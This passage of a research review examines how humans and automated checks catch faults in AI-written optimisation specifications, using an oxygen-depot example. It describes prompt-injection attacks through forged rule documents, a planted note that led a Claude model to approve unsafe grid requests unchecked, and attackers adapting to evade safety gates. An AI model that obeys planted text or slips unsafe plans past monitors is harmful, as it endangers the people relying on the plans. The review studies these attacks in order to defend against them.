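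*Comprehension Audits* provides similar evidence. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024. For changes made without AI, the figure was 46%. Some of this decline could reflect cleaner code, or automated reviewers that had already made the obvious comments. But automated review doesn't always reduce maintainers' work. After GitHub projects adopted the Copilot reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more changes and 14% more comments per change, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

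Less thorough review did no visible harm at the company with the output target. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix from the same author than by a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that hurried approval soon fills a system with faults. He and colleagues caution that both measures miss defects and incidents, and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the revert rate. Their caution applies even more to optimiser pipelines, because developers revert a change when something visibly goes wrong, and a plan that is optimal for the wrong problem may never show a fault that prompts anyone to check it.

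In the most direct test of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Because the danger was clear, most of the approvals probably came from inattention rather than misjudgement, although the study did not measure what the testers read. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

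In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93% and calls the problem "approval fatigue". A high rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans, which the agent presents before it starts work, is more informative. Permission requests interrupt people dozens of times, whereas a plan lets them judge whether the agent will do what they want. A specification that appears once a day would be more like a plan, so the 97% probably overstates how carelessly people would approve one. Still, users can reject a plan out of preference without finding an error in it.

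### Formal rules that people read and misjudge

Many researchers assume that people can check a system whose rules are written in formal logic, because every symbol has an exact meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this assumption with signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about time such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach the flag within 20 steps".

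The 62 participants came mostly from a general volunteer pool, with some recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant judged 30 cases, each showing a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether the rules were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), allowed blue to lose, or could not be satisfied by any plan. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

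Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants did no worse with formulas than with text or trees, although they preferred text. The length and nesting depth of the rules made no significant difference either, and familiarity with formal methods helped only a little.

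Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident in both cases.

The errors tended towards acceptance. Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but they were wrong far more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules allowed.

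The habit of checking whether a sensible plan fits the rules would help an attacker who drops a constraint. On the depot's second day, the specification without minimums still allows the correct plan, (40, 20, 10), so a reader who checks this way will find that plan and may approve the specification. The solver then returns (40, 30, 0) because it scores better.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people explore the rules before judging them. This time there were only two answers, that blue would always win or that it could lose, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw routes for the blue player. They needed three winning routes to accept a set of rules, or one losing route to reject it. For one of these groups, software also checked that each route obeyed the rules.

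| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Excluding eight participants who gave up, overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rules were valid, so the tendency to accept did not clearly recur. It may be weaker than the first experiment suggested, or the new task may have suppressed it.

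The routes drawn by the group without feedback suggest why examples helped so little. When the rules allowed a loss, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to draw real winning routes, but had not found the losing ones. One participant took the better approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to read constraints when the objective may have the wrong sign.

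People do better when they only have to restate a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a related notation. Participants got 15% to 24% of answers wrong, depending on the group, when translating short formulas into English, and 28% to 47% wrong when writing formulas from English. The good reading scores are evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the capture-the-flag results, but restating one formula is much easier than working out everything a set of rules permits.

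The most common writing error was leaving out "always", which makes a rule meant for the whole period apply only at its first moment. If the depot planned a week at a time, the equivalent error would guarantee hospital C its minimum only on Monday.

Siu and colleagues summarise older experiments on Z, a notation for specifying software, which had similarly mixed results. In one, trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning. In another, students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations only 63%.

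### Evidence closer to optimisation models

None of these experiments used linear programs or had an attacker. The oxygen problem might be easier to check than a temporal formula, since it fits in a few lines and uses only arithmetic. An industrial model with a million constraints would be harder to check, and its reader also has to judge the objective. The experiments may overstate how well people check specifications in practice, because half the cases in the capture-the-flag pool were faulty and the participants' only job was to judge them. A planner who rarely sees a faulty specification has less reason to look hard.

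Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a situation closer to the pipeline, in which people checked what a language model had written. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions. Each came with an assertion, a line of code specifying what must be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

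Programmers who missed a wrong assertion also spent less time on it, 97 seconds on average compared with 123 for those who caught it. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common. For that function, 92% of programmers judged the correct assertion accurately, but 10% did so for the incorrect one, which failed when an item appeared twice in a list.

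Some faults were easier to find. When ten more programmers worked through examples aloud, they often compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause, which works well if a whole clause is missing. In the main experiment, 75% of participants rejected an assertion that didn't require all the numbers to be integers. A dropped constraint may therefore be easier to spot than a shifted weight, provided the reader has the original rule at hand. In the oxygen example, that rule is in a separate document.

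The nearest evidence on optimisation involves experts with plenty of time. For the benchmark *FrontierOR* (2026), 15 PhD researchers spent three weeks comparing optimisation models and solver code with the published papers they came from. They found missing constraints, indexing errors and incomplete feasibility checks. So people can find such errors by reading, at least when they have a trusted original, but the study doesn't show how many they missed. Experts do miss some errors in program specifications, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that automated measures exposed five faulty or mislabelled ones that had passed human labelling.

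Other studies only ask people for their opinion of the specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Such ratings can show that a specification is readable, but they don't test whether a reader would notice a fault in it.

Wrong optimisation models also tend to look mostly right. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) examined 100 incorrect formulations from a small language model. In most of them, only a small fraction of the variables, constraints and objective terms were wrong, so a reader who spot-checks a few lines would usually see correct ones.

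### Why a summary in plain language may not help

A summary of unreadable formulas can fail to reveal a mistake in them, because the language model that writes it may be the one that misread the request. Suppose a forged line in the rule document leads the model to treat the guaranteed minimums as suspended this week. The model leaves them out of the specification and then reports that the plan meets every guarantee in force. The summary and the specification reflect the same misreading, so the planner sees no contradiction.

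Asking for a second reading may not help either. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that language models tend to make correlated errors, across repeated attempts by one model and across different models.

Even when the model has understood the request, a summary can hide a mistake in the specification. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, measured this with 3,234 pairs of written requirements and formal statements, many of which did not match. One language model translated the formal statement into English, and a second compared the translation with the requirement. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of mismatches that the second model detected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language. Amster and colleagues had expected this, because a model that sees the requirement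 tends to echo it in the translation. Similarly, because the planner asked that no hospital be badly short, a summary of the oxygen plan might say that none will be.

A model that isn't given the request can't repeat it when describing the specification. Given the specification without minimums, it might write that the plan minimises delivery and shortage costs, gives each hospital between zero and its full need, and uses at most 70 cylinders. That description is accurate, and the word "zero" is a clue, but the planner still has to notice that the minimums are missing.

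The benefit of such blind translation is also narrow. Amster and colleagues compared it with a single model that read both texts and had the same list of hints. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on correct statements, and detection of mismatches fell for three of the four formal languages. When the judges also saw the formal statement, the strongest one did almost no better than the single model. All the readers in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how much a blind summary would help a person.

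In the experiment on programmers, some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments that described the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers judged 54% of cases correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. Programmers were also more confident with an incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). A summary saying that the oxygen plan "balances delivery costs against shortages" is incomplete in the same way, because it is true whether a missing cylinder costs 10 or 1.

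A fluent explanation can also persuade a reviewer. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code uses a model to approve or block each of the agent's commands. That model sees the user's messages and the commands but not the agent's own messages, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the output of its tools made the check less accurate on a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. By contrast, a planner who receives only a summary sees the explanation but not the specification.

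## Checks that test the specification instead of the plan

**Behavioural testing** means changing one number in the problem, solving again, and checking whether the answer responds as it should. It may reveal a missing rule to someone who would never spot it by reading the formulas. For example, a tester could halve the number of cylinders at the depot and check whether hospital C still gets 10, or raise the cost of deliveries to C and check whether the total cost rises. The tester has to know how the answer should respond, but not what the right answer is.

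The specification without guaranteed minimums still gives the correct plan on a day with 90 cylinders. A tester can find the fault without waiting for a real shortage by lowering the stock in the specification to 45 and running the solver again. Under the correct specification, the three minimums use up all 45 cylinders, so (20, 15, 10) is the only allowed plan. The specification without minimums gives (40, 5, 0) instead. The same test catches an attacker's change to the minimum for C from 10 to 1, because the solver then returns (29, 15, 1).

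Whether a test catches an edit depends on what the tester checks. The edited specification passes a test that checks only whether the cost rises as the stock falls, because its cost rises from 490 with 90 cylinders to 510 with 70. The run with 45 cylinders does not test A's minimum, because A has the largest saving per cylinder and would still get its 20 if only that minimum were missing.

### Drastic changes and a threshold

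*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. A language model lists the constraints and cost terms it finds in the request. For each one, the system changes the relevant number drastically and solves again. For instance, it multiplies a capacity or cost by 0.001, and a demand or revenue by 100. If the best value moves by less than 5%, the system treats the constraint or term as missing and has the language model repair the program. A change of more than 30%, or a report that no plan exists, counts as a pass. The system logs changes in between but does not act on them.

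One benchmark contains 190 retail inventory problems in which shelf life, storage space, delivery times and other limits affect one another. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs directly to solve them, 91.1% of its plans were feasible but only 0.5% of its answers were correct. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.01% of the right value; a tolerance of 1% raises the figure to 3.7%. Peran and colleagues class the benchmark's answers as hand-verified, so a faulty answer key probably doesn't explain the gap.

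The full system, which also includes a step-by-step prompt and help with crashes, raised DeepSeek-V3.2 to 97.4% feasible and 5.8% correct. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 72.1% to 100% feasible and from 22.6% to 31.1% correct. The behavioural tests added nothing to these accuracy figures. On MAMO ComplexLP, where the problems are simpler, they raised Claude's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, correcting 11 answers and spoiling 2. Lian and colleagues explain that a drastic change can expose one missing piece. But on the retail problems the models had mostly misunderstood the whole structure, and a wrong structure can still respond plausibly.

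The method doesn't cover coefficients of the wrong size, so it can't catch most shifted weights. Correct constraints can also fail the test. Suppose the depot has a spare van that the best plan doesn't use. Cutting the van's capacity to a thousandth of its value doesn't change the result, so the system reports the capacity limit as missing, and the language model starts repairing a correct specification.

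### Responses that theory guarantees

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, July 2026) replaces the threshold with responses that must hold in any correct specification. The method starts from the typed table that the first pass of extraction produces. This table records whether the objective is maximised or minimised, and it determines the tests by giving each number a role, such as capacity, requirement, cost or reward.

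| Test | What changes | What must happen | Oxygen example with 70 cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Nothing | The specification minimises if the text asks for a minimum | "Cheaply" means minimise |
| Direction | One number goes up or down | A looser limit never worsens the result, and a higher cost never improves it | One more cylinder lowers the cost from 550 to 545 |
| Curvature | A limit takes three evenly spaced values | When minimising, the middle cost is at most the average of the other two | Stocks of 60, 70 and 80 cost 605, 550 and 500 |
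| Extreme limit | A capacity drops to zero, or a requirement becomes huge | No plan exists, provided a trusted reference confirms this | With no cylinders, nobody can meet the minimums |
| Prohibitive cost | One activity becomes extremely expensive | The result equals that of banning the activity | Not applicable, because every hospital has a minimum |
| No requirements | Every requirement drops to zero | A problem with only costs has a best value of exactly zero | If nobody needs oxygen, the cost is zero |
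| Exchange | Two similar items swap all their numbers | The result stays the same | Swapping A's and B's figures leaves the cost at 550 |

Other tests need no roles and check the code for faults. For example, deleting a constraint must never make the result worse.

A correct specification always passes these tests, for a different reason in each case. Raising the stock limit, like dropping a constraint, still allows every old plan, so if the minimum cost rises, the specification is not using the number as a stock limit. Deliveries are never negative, so raising the price of a delivery cannot make any plan cheaper or lower the minimum cost. In the exchange test, swapping all of A's and B's figures only renames the hospitals, so the minimum cost stays the same.

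A failed test therefore proves that the specification does not use the numbers in their stated roles, but a specification that misuses them can still pass every test. Li and Hai also prove that no threshold can give the same guarantee, because any threshold above zero flags some correct models and a threshold of zero flags no models. Their own guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and a correct model can still fail the prohibitive-cost test if its costs differ by more than the test's price range allows.

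The direction test also catches a single reversed term, which a record of the sense cannot. If C's delivery cost is reversed on the first day, the reported cost is 130. Raising that delivery cost from 9 to 10 then lowers the reported cost to 110, which could not happen if the term were entered correctly as a cost. The experiments did not include this edit, but the result follows from the test's definition.

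### Which edits the tests catch

Li and Hai took 326 correct models of NL4Opt word problems and produced 6,947 altered versions, each with one deliberate change. They ran their tests on each version twice, once with a trusted reference (a human-written declaration of the problem's structure) and once with only the information a working pipeline would have. They also reimplemented the threshold test without its repair loop and gave it the exact role of each number. The table shows the percentage of versions that each method flagged.

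| Change to a correct model | Tests with a trusted reference | Tests without one | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objective reversed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Constraint dropped | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| Objective term dropped | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| One number scaled tenfold | 38.8 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
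| Whole objective doubled (harmless) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| No change | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

The threshold test flags more faults in most rows, but it also flags 54.9% of the correct models. It flags 56.4% of the reversed objectives, which is only slightly higher, so it hardly distinguishes them from correct models.

The perfect score for reversed objectives comes from comparing the sense in the specification with the sense in the typed table. Dropped constraints are harder to catch because the extreme-limit test applies only when the reference confirms that the changed limit leaves no plan. That condition held for 270 of the 846 dropped constraints, and the tests caught all 270. Without a reference, the expected result has to come from the specification, which contains no trace of a deleted constraint. The pipeline also rejects any specification that omits a number from the typed table. This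 safeguard should catch many dropped constraints, but probably not the half-need rule, because the rule's only number of its own is a proportion and the safeguard doesn't count proportions.

The exchange test accounts for almost all detections of a tenfold error. Suppose the specification multiplies A's delivery cost by ten everywhere. Raising that cost still raises the total, so the test of that effect passes, and the other single-number tests pass for similar reasons. But on the second day, the faulty specification gives a cost of 1,330 before A and B swap all their figures and 1,245 after. A correct specification would give the same cost both times. The exchange test works only if the problem contains two items with the same kinds of numbers and the same place in the constraints.

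The eight kinds of change that are detectable in theory produced 1,321 altered versions that still had the correct best value. The tests caught 40.4% of these. The tests are quick on textbook problems, taking about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per model. Each run solves a problem as large as the original, so they could take a long time on an industrial model that needs hours to solve once.

### Misread roles and model judges

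The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the roles are right. In a trial of the full pipeline, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, read the roles from the text and wrote the specifications. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 NL4Opt specifications that had the correct final value. Li and Hai had a language model review all 155 and then checked part of its work by hand. In 3.2% of these cases the specification did misuse a number, as the flag indicated, and in another 20.0% it had some other fault. The remaining 76.8% came from misread roles, such as a per-item quantity that Qwen2.5-7B had labelled as a total limit. A more cautious version skips a test when the role conflicts with how the specification uses the number. It cut the 155 flags to 13, but the share of wrong specifications it caught fell from 27.6% to 15.9%.

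The study also asked language models to judge whether specifications were correct. The comparison used 132 altered models and 60 correct ones.

| Checker | Altered models flagged (%) | Correct models flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| Threshold test | 78.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7 | 20.0 |
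| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five answers | 93.2 | 11.7 |

The strongest judge caught far more of the altered models than the tests did. Part of the difference is artificial, because 24 of the models contained only a doubled objective or a redundant constraint, which the tests should not flag. Of the other 108, the tests caught 58.3%, and the tests and the judge together caught 98.1%. The tests caught only one model that the judge missed, while the judge caught 43 that the tests missed.

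The tests add certainty because a failed test identifies the number at fault and comes with a proof. The judges were as confident when they reported errors wrongly as when they reported them correctly. Most of their wrong reports called for whole numbers where the reference did not require them. A judge also reads text, so a planted sentence might sway it, but wording cannot change a solver's arithmetic once the numbers and their roles are fixed.

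### When the attacker also writes the expected answer

The roles and the specification come from the same text, so an attacker who alters that text can corrupt both. A forged delivery cost of 19 for C passes every test, just as it passes OptArgus's comparisons. If a forged line exempts C from the half-need rule, the table contains no minimum for C, so no test checks for one. The 100% detection of reversed objectives could drop to zero if a planted instruction changed the sense in both the table and the specification.

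This is an inference, because Li and Hai tested deliberate but non-adversarial errors and language models' natural mistakes, and no attacker tried to evade the tests. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can arise without an attacker in their own system. One language model both writes the program and lists the constraints to test, so the same misunderstanding can affect both.

The tests should still help when a planted instruction makes the model write something that differs from its own table, such as a cost with the wrong sign. A developer could extend this protection by extracting the sense in a separate call that includes the planner's message but not the supporting documents. That message doesn't contain prices, needs or rules, so these must be checked against a source that the attacker cannot edit.

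### Rules kept outside the pipeline

The depot could keep the half-need rule in a program that neither the language model nor a supplier can change. A developer can then check whether the specification allows any plan that breaks the rule. For this kind of question, *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist.

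For the depot, the conditions are everything in the specification plus $x_C < 10$. If the minimums are missing, the logic solver can return a plan such as (40, 30, 0), even on the first day, when the best plan is correct. If C's minimum is present, it proves that no such plan exists. The search covers all allowed plans instead of only the best one, so the weights don't matter, and the search also catches the missing minimum for A that the run with 45 cylinders doesn't reveal.

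ORSMT is mainly used to compare a written formulation with its code. Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, its repairs raised the share of outputs in which the two matched from 43.2% to 88.2%. But only 40.2% of outputs both matched and had the correct answer, so more than half of the matching pairs were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that a formulation and its code can agree while both omit the same requirement. Their system can also check requirements taken from the request, but those requirements would be vulnerable to altered text in the same way as the typed table. The method handles only linear formulas with exact fractions, and it leaves a question undecided when it cannot match the variables or translate a requirement.

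Independent rules take effort to write and keep current, which gives up some of the convenience that led people to use a language model. They also protect only what is on the list. The half-need rule depends on the table of needs, so if an attacker changes C's need from 20 to 2, the rule guarantees C only one cylinder. The table must therefore come from a protected source too. A developer can also protect an important weight, such as the shortage charge of 10, by fixing it in code.

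### Gates that simulate the consequences

Another independent check is a gate that simulates a plan's effects before anyone carries it out. Two 2026 studies of power grids tested such gates, and both show that how well a gate works depends heavily on the evidence it uses.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a gate between an agent and a simulated 14-node power grid. The agent could change a generator's output, open a line or cut supply to some customers. The gate calculated the resulting power flows and blocked any action that would overload a line, split the network or break another limit. The 500 trials under attack produced 421 unsafe proposals. A format check let all 421 through, and a keyword filter let 210 through. The gate blocked all 421 without blocking any safe actions, and typically took a fraction of a millisecond.

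The zero acceptance rate overstates the gate's reliability, because the gate and the grading used the same model of the grid. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the gate accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions. With an error of only 5%, it accepted 10.24%. The study also does not measure how easily anyone can mislead a language model, because the proposals came from a random process set to choose unsafe actions 84% of the time under attack.

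Qianxue Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, from November 2026, adds an attacker who falsifies the evidence. In its simulated local grid, the attacker controls the readings sent by 26 solar installations. Each request would let some of the installations feed in more power, and a request is unsafe if the voltage would rise too high anywhere on the grid. A gate that used the same readings as the agent, and screened them for bad data, approved 95% of unsafe requests. When the gate also checked the voltage at up to four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not reach, and tried out part of the change first, it approved 3.1%.

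The gate with independent readings also rejected more safe requests, 22% compared with 3% for the gate without them. Everyday use would produce fewer of these rejections, because the study used only requests close to the limit. Increasing the safety margin instead worked much worse. With a margin of 1%, the gate without independent readings rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones.

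How a gate uses independent evidence also matters. Xia also fed the same four meter readings into the program that estimates the state of the whole grid, and the program averaged them with the false ones. With both methods set to reject safe requests equally often, averaging led to the approval of 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% when the readings could override the estimate. The depot should therefore use a count from the loading bay to replace or reject a doubtful stock figure, not average the two.

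Attackers who adapted to the gate did better. At first they got 87% of unsafe requests past it by exploiting its forecast of how much the voltage would rise. After Xia changed the forecast to use the operator's own settings, they got 20% through. The gate also approved 12% of unsafe requests when an honest mistake in the grid's records put an installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, partly because the meters carried the same wrong labels.

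The study included three Claude models as agents. Without a gate, they still usually read the meters, and false readings alone never led them to cause a violation. But a planted note that verification was unnecessary led Haiku 5.5 to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. A compulsory gate stopped both requests.

Like other feasibility checks, these gates would miss most edits to an objective. To catch a plan that buys from the most expensive generators, a gate would also have to calculate its cost using prices from an independent source.

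### Keeping untrusted text away from the formulas

Developers can also restrict what an outside document can change. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and applies those labels to anything derived from it. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then decides whether an action is allowed, so a sentence planted in a document cannot override the rule.

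A system could do little if it had to treat everything as untrusted after reading one outside email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. If the task depends on the contents, a second model with no tools reads the text and replies in a fixed format, such as a single number.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the rules enforced and both agents using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, because the basic agent ran into the restrictions more often. With the rules switched off, its extra machinery lowered performance by a modest 6.3%. However, AgentDojo tests actions such as sending messages and contains no optimisation models.

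In the oxygen pipeline, this design could let the price list fill in three delivery costs and nothing else. An instruction hidden in the list could no longer reverse the objective or delete a minimum, but a false price in the right field would still be accepted. The rule document is harder to confine because its purpose is to change constraints. A forged exemption would take effect if the system applies the document's rules without confirmation, so preventing this requires a person to confirm each new rule.

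### Showing the user where candidate versions differ

The person who made the request can supply evidence that an attacker usually can't edit. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called pick that collects this evidence without asking anyone to read formulas. A language model writes several versions of a rule, typically about four. The tool computes concrete cases that some versions accept and others reject, then shows the user two cases at a time. Each answer counts for or against every version, and the tool drops any version that conflicts with two answers. The process can end with one version or none.

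If one version of the oxygen specification included C's minimum and another did not, the tool could show the planner the plan (40, 30, 0). A planner who overlooks a missing line among the formulas would probably still reject a plan that gives a hospital no oxygen. The tool finds this revealing case for the planner, whereas people in the capture-the-flag experiments had to think of the losing case themselves and often failed to.

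The study tested text patterns and rules about who may access a file or system. A control group of 50 participants chose a version from a list. Two other groups of 50 judged examples, one with the list visible and one without it. The table gives the percentage who reached the right result.

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
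| Strings of a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounts | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to a gradebook | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

In five of the seven tasks, at least one of the groups that judged examples did significantly better than the control group. Experience did not substitute for the examples, since none of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used text patterns solved both the string task and the date task.

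The date task is the most relevant to an attack, because none of its versions was correct. About two-thirds of the people who judged examples rejected every version, compared with 26% of those who chose from the list. In the access-rule task, people who judged examples were also more likely than those who chose from the list to reject every version when one was correct. That mistake means starting again, which is safer than approving the wrong rule.

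In a third domain, temporal logic, novices with the tool reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% to 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. These results are only roughly comparable, because the trained people had to write the formulas themselves.

Prasad and colleagues did not report how long participants took. Their method also requires cases that a person can judge quickly, and nobody can quickly judge a delivery list with thousands of entries. An attacker could exploit the choice of versions. If a language model writes them all from the same forged rule document, none may include C's minimum, and the tool may never show a plan in which C gets too little. Writing one version from only the planner's message and protected rules would help. Shifted weights would still be hard to detect, because every version may allow the same plans and differ only in how it ranks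 them. The tool could ask the planner to choose between (40, 20, 10) and (30, 30, 10), but the planner can't tell which is better without the true delivery costs.
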